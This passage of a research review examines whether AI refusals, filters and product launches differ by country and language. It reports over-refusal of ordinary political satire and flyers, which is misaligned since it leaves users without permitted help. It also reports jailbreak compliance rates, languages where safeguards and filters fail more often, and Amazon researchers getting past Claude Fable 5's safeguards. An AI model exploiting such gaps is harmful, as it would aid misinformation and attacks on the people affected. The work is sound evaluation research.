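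Running the whole study again may be impossible. The commercial models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Few people still use the products whose rates the study reports. Pal (2026) notes in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* that Google had scheduled one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to shut down on June 1, 2026.

### The same harmful requests from five cities

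Pal, an independent researcher, tested whether models give more help with harmful requests when the requests seem to come from one city rather than another. He took English requests from a public test set designed to get past refusals and sent them through VPNs in Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin. He ran the test three times for each model in each city, at different hours, and collected about 400 replies in total. An AI classifier judged whether each reply did what the request asked. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with, so higher numbers are worse.

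| Model | Tokyo | Mumbai | San Francisco | Moscow | Berlin | How Pal reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 29.1 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 30.2 | Gateway |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 51.2 | 47.9 | Gateway |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 14.6 | 10.4 | Gateway |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.4 | 10.1 | 8.8 | No usable data | No access | Directly |

For the three models with results from all five cities, Pal shuffled the city labels 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce differences as large as those observed. For every model, at least 18% of the shuffles produced differences that large, which is far too many to suggest a real effect of location.

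A test like this can miss a small effect. With 400 replies and a compliance rate near 12%, chance alone moves DeepSeek-V3's result by about 1.6 points (the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n)). For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that one city differs from the other four, the difference has to be about 2.8 × 1.6 × √1.25, or roughly 5 points. For Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, whose rates are closer to 50% and therefore noisier, it has to be 7 to 8 points. These limits are quite loose for the safer models. For example, the test would probably have missed DeepSeek-V3 helping with a third more harmful requests in one city than elsewhere (16% instead of 12%). It would easily have detected a gap as big as the one Lipphardt and colleagues reported for Gemini.

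A more basic problem is that Pal reached three of the four models through a gateway, an intermediary that forwards each request to a company hosting the model. It is unclear whether the gateway passes on the user's location. If it doesn't, the host could not have treated requests from Moscow differently from requests from Tokyo. The gateway could also switch hosts between runs. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B are openly downloadable models that many companies can run, so even a clear difference between cities might have been weak evidence of the developers' own policies.

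Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was queried directly. It was unavailable from Berlin because Google doesn't offer its free tier in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and two of three connection attempts from Moscow failed. The rates from the three remaining cities were similar, at 8.8% to 10.1%, but three cities are too few to support much of a conclusion. Gemini was about as resistant in Mumbai as in San Francisco, and India has no comprehensive AI law.

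Moscow had the highest compliance rate for all three gateway models, by about 3 points over each model's average. If location had no effect, one city would top all three lists 4% of the time. Pal draws no conclusion from the pattern because he noticed it only after seeing the results and the difference is below his detection limits. The earlier audit by Lipphardt and colleagues found models more restrictive in Russia, whereas Pal's figures, taken at face value, suggest they are more compliant there. The two audits used different models and prompts, so both patterns could be real, but the evidence for each is too weak to require an explanation that reconciles them.

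### Criticism of governments, requested from Australia

To test the effect of laws absorbed in training, researchers must instead keep the user in one place and change the subject of the request. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ran such a test in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers sent English requests about ten jurisdictions to ten models from six companies, always from an internet address in Australia. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers repeated every request five times to guard against one-off refusals, and analysed 13,524 replies.

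When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or institution, the models refused 34% of the time for the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% for the permissive ones. For both groups, they declined to give a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time and refused to justify or joke about violence against the authorities more than 90% of the time.

The gap in refusal rates between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions varied widely by model. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 30% of those about restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, respectively. GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both groups (23% and 24%), and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. A developer can evidently build a capable model without this gap.

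The researchers kept the user's location and language constant and turned off the optional safety filters that the cloud hosts provide, so the difference most likely lies in the models themselves. The Board could not tell whether it came from their training text, later safety training, or a deliberate decision by the company. Some replies mentioned the law, such as one in which Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy. But a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it made no protest flyers about any political leader, yet it produced all five that the researchers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

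The legal explanation doesn't fit Taiwan, which protects political speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive, in which case the refusals would reflect political controversy more than law.

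By contrast, an earlier paper, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), tested mostly older models on politically sensitive prompts and concluded that refusals did not differ by the country concerned. The two results may be compatible, since the Board found a gap only for flyers and limericks, and only in some models. Because the Board covered only ten jurisdictions, its figures of 34% and 14% are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size worldwide.

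The Board sent no requests from inside the restrictive countries, so none of this shows how the models respond to people there. If the models behave the same way there, a Cambodian who wants to criticise the king gets less help than a Chilean who wants to criticise the president. The models seem to have been influenced by a law that Cambodia actively enforces, so the lack of an AI regulator would not be the cause of this difference.

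### Why more refusal is not more safety

A refusal makes people safer only if the request was dangerous, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Refusing to write a limerick about a president mostly shields the president from mockery. A single refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal, so it can rise while a model becomes less useful and no safer.

Soft moderation is even harder to interpret. Lipphardt and colleagues included a reply in which Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed with a claim that gay people are a burden on society and said that everyone deserves respect. They also included a Qwen 3 reply about the persecution of Uyghurs that repeated the Chinese government's denials. A country with a higher moderation rate could therefore be getting more rebuttals of hate speech or more propaganda. For the same reason, the higher total for Zulu doesn't show that Zulu speakers are better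 protected. Whether safeguards catch dangerous requests in such languages is a separate question.

Fewer refusals aren't a sign of quality either. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused the Board's requests for political criticism, which seems good for free expression, but they also had the lowest refusal rates for requests to justify or joke about violence against the authorities. They refused 73% and 72% of those requests, while most other models refused over 90%. Of the three studies, only Pal's uses a measure on which a higher number is plainly worse for safety.

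The finding about access is the most certain, because the developers' own servers reported the blocks. The differences between languages are also real for the models that Lipphardt and colleagues tested, but they are not evidence about the effect of location. The Board has good evidence that some models are more reluctant to criticise certain governments, wherever the user is. The main evidence that a model treats the same request differently in different countries is the Gemini result from India and Brazil, which nobody has yet repeated.

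No study here found a developer weakening its refusals of harmful requests in a country without an AI regulator, but the search has been narrow. South Africa is the only sub-Saharan African country from which any of these researchers sent requests. All three teams also used the programming interfaces meant for software developers. Most people instead use apps, where a company is more likely to add its own filters and tell the model where the user is.

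## Are models tested and protected equally well in every language?

A safeguard that works in English may fail in Urdu, even where a company's policy is the same for everyone. The best recent measurements show large differences between languages, but safeguards aren't consistently weaker outside English. Most of the models tested date from 2024, so the exact figures probably don't describe today's products.

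### Why a safeguard can be weaker in another language

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests paired with suitable replies. If most of these examples are in English, the training has to carry over to languages with few examples or none. The model is usually less proficient in those languages, too. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* notes that only about 8% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English.

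A filter in front of the model is usually a separate, smaller model that checks requests against categories of harm, such as violence or defamation, and blocks any that match. It needs labelled examples in each language, and it can only catch harms that its designers thought to list.

Other safeguards depend on a model's factual knowledge. To decline to write fake news, a model has to recognise that the story is false, or may be. It is likely to do this better for a claim about what a White House press secretary said than for a rumour in Kathmandu.

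A developer can miss these weaknesses by translating its English tests. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test written for Western users and then translated into Hindi may contain few of the questions Indians ask about symptoms and care. A model could pass the test without the developer learning much about how it answers those questions.

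### Requests for fake news in eight languages

The most detailed recent study of safeguards by language, *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), is about misinformation. The team collected false claims that fact-checkers had debunked in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. Someone from each region chose claims that could do harm if they spread. The team turned these into 440 requests to write an article, such as one stating that an HPV vaccine causes infertility, and translated every request by hand into the study's eight languages. They call the collection GlobalLies.

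Native speakers then read the replies and marked whether the model had written the article or declined because the claim was false. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with, averaged over the regions the claims came from, so higher numbers are worse. The last column shows how often Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta offers to developers, flagged requests in a larger, similar set as unsafe, so higher numbers are better in that column.

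| Language | Llama 3.3 complied | GPT-4o complied | Qwen 2.5 complied | Llama Guard 3 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 86% | 76% | 43% |
| French | 79% | 94% | 94% | 38% |
| Arabic | 92% | 92% | 92% | 47% |
| Turkish | 87% | 84% | 93% | 34% |
| Farsi | 89% | 89% | 87% | 32% |
| Urdu | 92% | 97% | 93% | 50% |
| Nepali | 99% | 91% | 96% | 42% |
| Igbo | 94% | 64% | Not reported | 9% |

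The safest reading of Khan and colleagues' figures is that English was among the best languages for each model, and that which other languages did badly depended on the model. French was among the worst for GPT-4o, but Llama did about as well in French as in English. Khan and colleagues conclude that English consistently has the lowest rates, but GPT-4o did slightly better in Turkish and far better in Igbo, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in Nigeria.

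English speakers weren't well protected either. The three models complied with roughly four out of five English requests for articles they should have declined to write. These requests are also among the milder ones that safeguards are meant to stop. Models may be much more consistent across languages when someone asks for help with a weapon, but GlobalLies has no data on that.

To explain the odd Igbo result, Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o refuses more when it knows a language poorly. If so, the refusals came from the model's weak Igbo rather than from a safeguard, and a later model with better Igbo could be less safe in it. The team also found no significant relationship between compliance in a language and that language's share of a large public collection of web text. A test of only eight languages could easily miss a real relationship, but the result doesn't support the theory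 that more text means better protection.

### The language of the request and the country it is about

Whether a model would write a false claim depended on the country involved as well as the language. In one English example, GPT-4o wrote an article accusing Najib Mikati, then Lebanon's prime minister, of profiting from Syrian refugees, but declined to write the same article about Keir Starmer.

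Khan and colleagues made a version of each claim for each of 195 countries by changing the country, city or person it named. They sent Llama about 84,000 of these requests in each language and had an AI judge score the replies. The judge had agreed with the human readers 90% of the time on the earlier set. In English, Llama complied with 83% of the requests about Eswatini, 82% of those about Yemen and 66% of those about the United States.

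Countries with a lower Human Development Index, the UN's measure of income, education and health, tended to have higher rates. In English, this relationship was statistically significant but weak. The correlation was –0.36, so the index accounts for about 13% of the variation between countries, and the fitted line predicts a gap of only about 5 points between the least and most developed countries. The relationship wasn't significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

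Using the same claims for every country also narrowed some large gaps between countries. In the first experiment, Llama complied in French with 49% of the requests about the United States and 89% of those about Cameroon, but the two sets contained different claims, with only 50 to 60 in each. When the claims were the same, Llama complied in French with 60% of the requests about North America and 68% of those about sub-Saharan Africa.

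The larger run makes the language ranking somewhat less certain. Averaged over twelve world regions, Llama's rate was about 75% in English, 72% in Urdu and 58% in Farsi. The human readers had put it at 80%, 92% and 89%, respectively. The substituted names may have changed how the model behaved, or the AI judge, whose agreement with people was notably worse in Igbo, may have misread replies in some languages. Comparisons between countries within one language are probably more reliable, because the judge's mistakes should be similar for every country.

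One pattern in the larger run is harder to blame on a bad judge. In English, Llama complied with 77% of the requests for a false story about a country but only 41% of those about a named public figure, such as an entertainer or athlete. In French, the rates were 70% and 37%. The gap was much smaller in the other languages, at 81% and 76% in Nepali, 74% and 68% in Urdu, and 90% and 83% in Turkish. Llama had evidently learned some caution about defaming people in English and French, but much less in the others. A judge that was simply too strict or too lenient in Nepali would shift both Nepali figures. To hide a gap like the 36 points in English, it would have to err differently on the two kinds of request.

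This is close to what unequal protection would look like under a single policy. If Meta trained the caution mostly in English and French, or on text in which such caution is common, Nepali celebrities would get less protection from invented scandals without Meta ever deciding that they deserve less.

### Filters and fact-checking

Llama Guard 3 flagged 43% of the English requests and 9% of the Igbo ones, so Igbo speakers are much less likely to benefit from the filter. The first version of Llama Guard flagged 4% in English and 1% in Igbo, which means most of the improvement since then has been in English. Khan and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to a new category for defamation. ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, flagged 6% of requests in English and none in Igbo.

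Llama Guard 3 had its highest flagging rate in Urdu, at 50%, but the team tested the filters only on false claims. Without a matching set of harmless requests, we can't tell whether the filter is more accurate in Urdu than in English or just blocks Urdu more readily. Many of the claims also fit none of the filter's categories. For example, a false story about American job numbers defames nobody in particular, so the filter would let it through in any language.

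The study does measure wrongful blocking for a different safeguard, an automatic fact-check. The system searches the web for five documents about the claim, and a model judges whether they support it. This cut the number of false articles by up to 53%. Khan and colleagues added 400 requests about true events to see how the fact-check affected honest users.

The check wrongly rejected about 34% of true claims in English and about 63% in Urdu. The Urdu figure varied widely by subject, from 26% for claims about Pakistan to 85% for those about Nepal, presumably because the search found little in Urdu about Nepal. A journalist in Lahore could use such a tool for local news, but it would be nearly useless for news from Nepal. For claims in Igbo about Nigeria, the check misjudged 42% of the true claims and 42% of the false ones, which is not much better than chance.

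Adding a fact-check everywhere would therefore affect speakers of different languages unequally. Urdu speakers would see fewer false articles than English speakers, but they would also lose far more true ones.

### Answers that assume the wrong country

The language of a prompt can also lead a model to give advice that is accurate for a country other than the user's. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (June 2026) tested this on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and legal protection against discrimination, without naming a country. They gave the prompts to seven models in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual reader marked which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. A second reader checked 150 of the answers and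 agreed with the first on 83% of them.

With no extra instructions, the American models gave US rules in 29% of their English answers. Most of the rest compared several countries or kept to general principles, which is sensible when the question names no country. When the researchers told all seven models to give a single answer, 75% of the English answers described US rules and 53% of the Chinese answers described China's, with every model leaning the same way.

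The audit measured which jurisdiction a model assumed, not whether its answer was dangerous. Its prompts also gave unusually little context, whereas in real use the chat app may supply the user's location or the user might mention it. But the result suggests that language can put an English speaker in Ghana at a disadvantage too. A dismissed worker in Accra who asks about her rights in perfect English could still get an account of American employment law, which may not apply to her.

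A Chinese speaker in Malaysia or Canada has the same problem with Chinese law. This failure comes from a mismatch between a user's language and her country, so it can also affect people in countries with strong regulators. Companies could reduce it cheaply by having the model ask where the user is, or state at the start which country's rules it is describing.

### What companies agreed to test in New Delhi

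The safety frameworks leave companies to decide which languages to test in. The only joint promise about this is in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on February 19, 2026.

There are two commitments. Under the first, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", as the Indian ministry put it in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second, they will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, tests and expertise for evaluating AI in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, according to Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026). (On stage, the minister announced two commitments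 and then listed four. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that the last three were versions of the multilingual one.)

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) overstates what these commitments cover by calling them "safety commitments". The minister described the aim of the second as ensuring that AI "works effectively across languages and across countries". A company could meet that aim by checking whether its model gives good farming advice in Marathi, without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests in Marathi.

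The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names eleven signatories:

- Global companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

CPPR's *India AI Summit* puts the total at 13, as Singh and colleagues do. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the eleven, although people in many low-enforcement countries can use their models.

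The Asia Group reports that the usage data is due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, but gives no date for the multilingual testing. It expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that came out of the G7. As of late 2026, therefore, no signatory has missed a deadline, and without a date for the multilingual testing, it is hard to see how one could be late on it.

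Several signatories presented related work at the summit. Anthropic said it would develop locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Sarvam launched two models that cover 22 Indian languages, and Cohere's research arm launched models that cover more than 70. These companies must have started the work before they signed, so it is weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. New models in more languages also increase the need for safety testing rather than meet it.

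Bhatia and colleagues, who work for digital rights groups and universities, welcomed the multilingual commitment but worried that it could become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one evaluation. Few evaluations test a model in the setting where people will use it. Bhatia and colleagues would like independent groups to run tests and companies to publish detailed results from their own tests.

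Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built a test called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long an answer patients will read. Karya, which pays people in India for digital work, took part in an exercise that collected 90,000 human judgements of 30 models in ten languages, according to slides from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The slides recommend building a separate test for each language and culture, and not releasing a test whose results will inform important decisions. This needn't conflict with the call for openness, since a company can publish its scores and methods while keeping the questions private.

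A useful report would need to give a separate score for each language. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in nine languages and 45% in a tenth. Its average is 90%, which looks fine, but speakers of the tenth language could not tell from it that the safeguard fails more often than it works in their language. The report would also need to say whether the requests were written by native speakers or translated, and how often the model refused harmless requests.

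### Is it the language or the missing regulator?

Igbo, Nepali and Urdu are spoken mainly in countries without a comprehensive AI law. One way to test whether the missing law explains any of the gaps is to compare small European Union languages, such as Maltese and Estonian, with much larger languages in low-enforcement countries, such as Hausa and Bengali. If regulation drives protection, the small EU languages should be better protected.

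GlobalLies can't settle this because the only official EU languages it covers are English and French, which are both widely spoken. The moderation figures for Zulu and German in the larger location audit can't settle it either, because more moderation doesn't necessarily mean more safety.

GlobalLies compares results by the country each false claim was about, and it gives little sign that European law made a difference. In English, Llama complied with 71% of requests about Western Europe, compared with 76% for both Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. For Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, the rates for Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa were also close, differing by about one percentage point. Yet several Eastern European countries are in the EU and have the same AI Act as France. The models seem to have been more careful about rich and prominent countries, regardless of the law there.

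But this isn't a fair test of the AI Act, because developers released these models more than a year before the European AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the figures concern the targets of false stories rather than the people using the model. A fair test would require running the same requests on models released before and after August 2026, in Maltese and Estonian as well as Hausa and Bengali, with native speakers judging the replies.

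Even then, a better result for Maltese would be hard to interpret. The EU is legally required to publish its laws in all 24 of its official languages, so Maltese has far more professionally translated text than most languages of its size. That text could make a model better at Maltese even if no developer had considered regulators.

Language also affects who benefits if European regulation works. A company can't easily train a model to refuse harmful requests in French only when the user is in France. If EU pressure led developers to improve their safeguards in French and Portuguese, people who use those languages in Senegal and Mozambique would probably benefit too. Hausa and Bengali speakers would have to rely on whatever improvements carried over from other languages, or on developers voluntarily improving safeguards in Hausa and Bengali.

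## Do launch dates and product terms follow each country's law?

A launch date is always a decision, whereas a filter may be weak in Igbo without anyone intending it. Companies usually announce their launch dates, and their notices from 2025 and 2026 suggest that law affects who gets a product and when, though often it is privacy law rather than AI law. The most abrupt changes came in June 2026, when the US government held back new models from users in every country.

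### What a launch order can show

In a staged launch, a company releases a model or feature in some countries before others. It may be delaying the product where the rules are strict or testing it where they are weak. It may also choose where to start for reasons that have little to do with the rules, such as where it has the most customers, supports the language or has enough computing capacity.

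Suppose a health feature launches in Kenya in January and in Germany in June. Lawyers may have needed the five months to satisfy European regulators, or managers may have wanted to test the feature on Kenyans first to find its faults. The dates would be the same either way, so we can't infer the company's motive from them.

The company's internal launch plan could show whether Kenya was a test site, if it recorded why managers chose each country and which faults they already knew about. Outsiders would also need to know how many early users lived in each country, what went wrong there and what the company fixed before expanding the launch. If Kenya was a test site, these records would show that managers chose it for its weak rules and gave its users a less finished or less protected version. If legal concerns delayed a launch, there would be legal reviews or letters to a regulator. If the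 company ordered its launches for commercial reasons, there would be revenue forecasts or plans for language support and server capacity.

Companies publish hardly any of this, but they do publish dates, countries and sometimes a reason. The ten launches in the table come mainly from the companies' own notices. (The EEA is the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.)

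| Launch | Who got it first | Who waited or missed out | Company's stated reason | Safeguards along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription (August 2025) | India | 170 more countries followed, then the rest from January 16, 2026 | Affordability; learning from feedback | No change known |
| Film-rating limits on Meta AI's replies to teens (October 2025) | US, UK, Canada and Australia, in English | Everywhere else | None for the order | The launch is itself a safeguard |
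| Parental controls for Meta's AI characters (announced October 2025) | Planned for the same four countries | Everywhere else | Care with changes that affect billions of users | Meta paused teens' access to the characters worldwide in January 2026 |
| Posts and ads chosen using chats with Meta AI (December 2025) | Most regions | EU, UK and South Korea | More relevant content (a reason for the change, not the exclusions) | Instagram dropped an assurance about sharing identifying details |
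| ChatGPT Health, early access (January 2026) | A small group outside Europe | EEA, Switzerland and UK | Learning from early users; none for the exclusions | Health data stayed in a separate space |
| ChatGPT age prediction (January 2026) | Consumer accounts outside the EU | EU, by some weeks | "Regional requirements" | Adults in Italy may need both a selfie and an ID to lift teen limits |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 9, 2026) | General release | Everyone, from June 12 to July 1 | US export controls | Anthropic added a filter for cyber requests |
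| Claude Mythos 5 (June 9, 2026) | Trusted partners; after the withdrawal, US organisations | Partners abroad | US government approval | No change known |
| GPT-5.6 (June 26, 2026) | Trusted partners whose names the US government had | Everyone else, until July | US government request | Testing continued during the preview |
| Health in ChatGPT, full launch (July 2026) | US adults | Everywhere else | None for starting with the US | Permission prompts replaced the separate space |

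Companies rarely cite computing capacity as a reason for treating countries differently. OpenAI cited it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) for limiting a faster version of the model, but that limit applied to customers rather than countries.

### Features that skipped Europe

In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI products to choose the posts and ads they see. It said it would not use some sensitive subjects, such as ethnic origin, to target ads. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users at the time. The change took effect in most regions on December 16, but not in the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025).

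Instagram's privacy policy changed on the same day. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, compared the two versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. In the old policy, Instagram assured users that it would not share identifying details, such as a username, with third parties unless the user had put them in a message to the AI. The new policy omitted that assurance.

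Here the legal explanation fits better than the commercial one. Britain, like the EU and South Korea, has a strict privacy law and an authority that enforces it. It is also a rich, English-speaking advertising market, so neither language nor revenue explains why Meta left it out and included the United States. Nor does AI law explain the exclusion, since Britain had no comprehensive one. Privacy law may not be a sufficient explanation either, because Brazil also has a data protection law and authority but was not among the reported exclusions.

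ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot, was similarly restricted at first. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) opened a waitlist to users outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, without explaining the exclusions. Euronews (2026) pointed to those places' stricter health and data rules. That explanation is plausible, and the exclusion of Switzerland and the UK, which are outside the EU, again suggests that the reason was privacy law rather than the EU AI Act.

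In July OpenAI fully launched the feature only in the United States. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* confirmed that it remained blocked in the EU, Switzerland and the UK. Users in Canada and Ghana didn't get the full launch either, which European law can't explain. This may be partly because the medical records come from US hospital systems, but the feature also works with Apple Health, which people use in many countries.

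### Safeguards that arrived country by country

Meta introduced protections for teenagers in a few countries first, as one might expect with a new product. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described limits meant to keep its AI's replies to teens within what a film rated for ages 13 and up would show. The limits began in English in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Meta planned to start in the same countries with controls that would let parents block its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Digital Watch's *Meta rolls out restricted teen accounts across platforms* reported that Meta had also started with these four countries when it extended its restricted accounts for teens to Facebook and Messenger.

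Neither AI law nor language explains this choice well. The EU had the most developed AI law, but no EU country was on the list, not even English-speaking Ireland. Ghana and Nigeria, where English is also widely used, were not on it either. The four countries on the list are rich and English-speaking, and politicians in all of them have pressed social media companies about teenagers, so revenue and political pressure are both possible reasons.

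Teens elsewhere could still use the AI products while they waited for the new limits. Meta said it already restricted teens to a small set of characters, which it had designed not to encourage self-harm or disordered eating. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teens' access to the existing characters in every country until a new version was ready. Meta may have been able to do this everywhere at once because switching a product off requires no translation.

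Strict rules appear to have delayed one safeguard in the EU, OpenAI's age prediction. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day the person is active. If it suspects a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the rollout began in January, and the EU was to follow within weeks "to account for regional requirements". A teenager in Nigeria may therefore have received this protection before one in France. Privacy law is a likely cause of the delay, since the system profiles people's behaviour.

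If ChatGPT wrongly classifies an adult as a teen, the adult can prove their age through an outside company. The evidence required varies by country, and in Italy it may include both a live selfie and a government ID, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a page for Brazil, *O Estatuto da Criança e do Adolescente Digital do Brasil* (2026), which presents age prediction and parental controls as part of its compliance with the country's law on protecting children online. But six months earlier OpenAI had announced the same age prediction system for consumer accounts generally, so the page is weak evidence that Brazilian law produced the safeguard. The law could matter more if OpenAI wanted to drop age prediction, because Brazilian authorities would have grounds to object, while a country without such a law would have to rely on persuasion.

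### Whose laws the privacy policies mention

Privacy policies give a longer record of how companies adapt their terms to each place than launch notices, which cover single features. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of these policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI developers, up to August 2025. They sorted 3,463 changes between versions by subject.

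Companies wrote location-specific terms mainly for places where breaking the law is costly. The EU ranked first, followed by US states, especially California, and the UK, Brazil, Canada and Australia also appeared. For example, OpenAI has a separate European policy, and Anthropic has a section for residents of Brazil. Meta's AI terms prohibit users from uploading images of people from Illinois or Texas without legal authority to consent for them. Both states restrict the use of biometric data, and Facebook's photo-tagging feature had led to a $1.4 billion settlement. Tao and colleagues single out no country in Africa or South Asia.

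The timing of some policy edits also suggests that enforcement prompted them. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for using data and notices on model training and children's consent. Ireland's data protection authority went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months later. By contrast, a 2023 US executive order on AI, aimed mostly at federal agencies, had no visible effect on the policies. Tao and colleagues treat these matches in timing as correlations, and many other edits coincided with product launches.

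A special section for Europeans doesn't necessarily mean that everyone else gets worse treatment. In the researchers' coding, OpenAI's European policy and its general one cover nearly the same topics, including a way to opt out of model training. European vocabulary has also spread. DeepSeek is among the companies that name a "data controller", a term from EU privacy law. However, the coding records only whether a policy mentions a topic, not how strong the user's rights are or whether staff respect them. It also leaves out the main privacy policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI.

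Some companies have recently replaced the names of particular laws in their policies with phrases such as "applicable privacy laws". They then don't have to rewrite the policy whenever another state passes a law, and the new wording may automatically cover a country that adopts a privacy law later. A promise to follow applicable privacy law adds nothing for someone in a country that has no such law.

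### When Washington set the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

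The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a licence requirement covering every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to.

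On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter, which was the same for users in Accra and Berlin. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of this. On June 26, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, an arrangement it described as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI began widening the preview globally on July 7, according to 9to5Mac, and released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios'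 *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The export order treated Germany, which is under the European AI Office, the same as Ghana, which has no such authority. People in both countries counted as foreigners, and neither government had a say. The order's effect on safety abroad was mixed. Everyone eventually got the new filter, but a power company in Ghana that wanted Mythos to find security flaws in its own systems would have had to wait behind American companies. OpenAI said of its own preview that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners around the world. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign. A developer that could check nationality might have to cut off only foreigners.

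### Were low-enforcement countries test sites?

ChatGPT Go is the clearest case of a company trying a product in a poorer country first. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, said OpenAI would start in India and "learn from feedback before expanding to other countries", as quoted in GMX's *OpenAI rolls out cheapest ChatGPT plan in India for under 5 USD*. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) that early demand had helped it decide to offer the plan globally.

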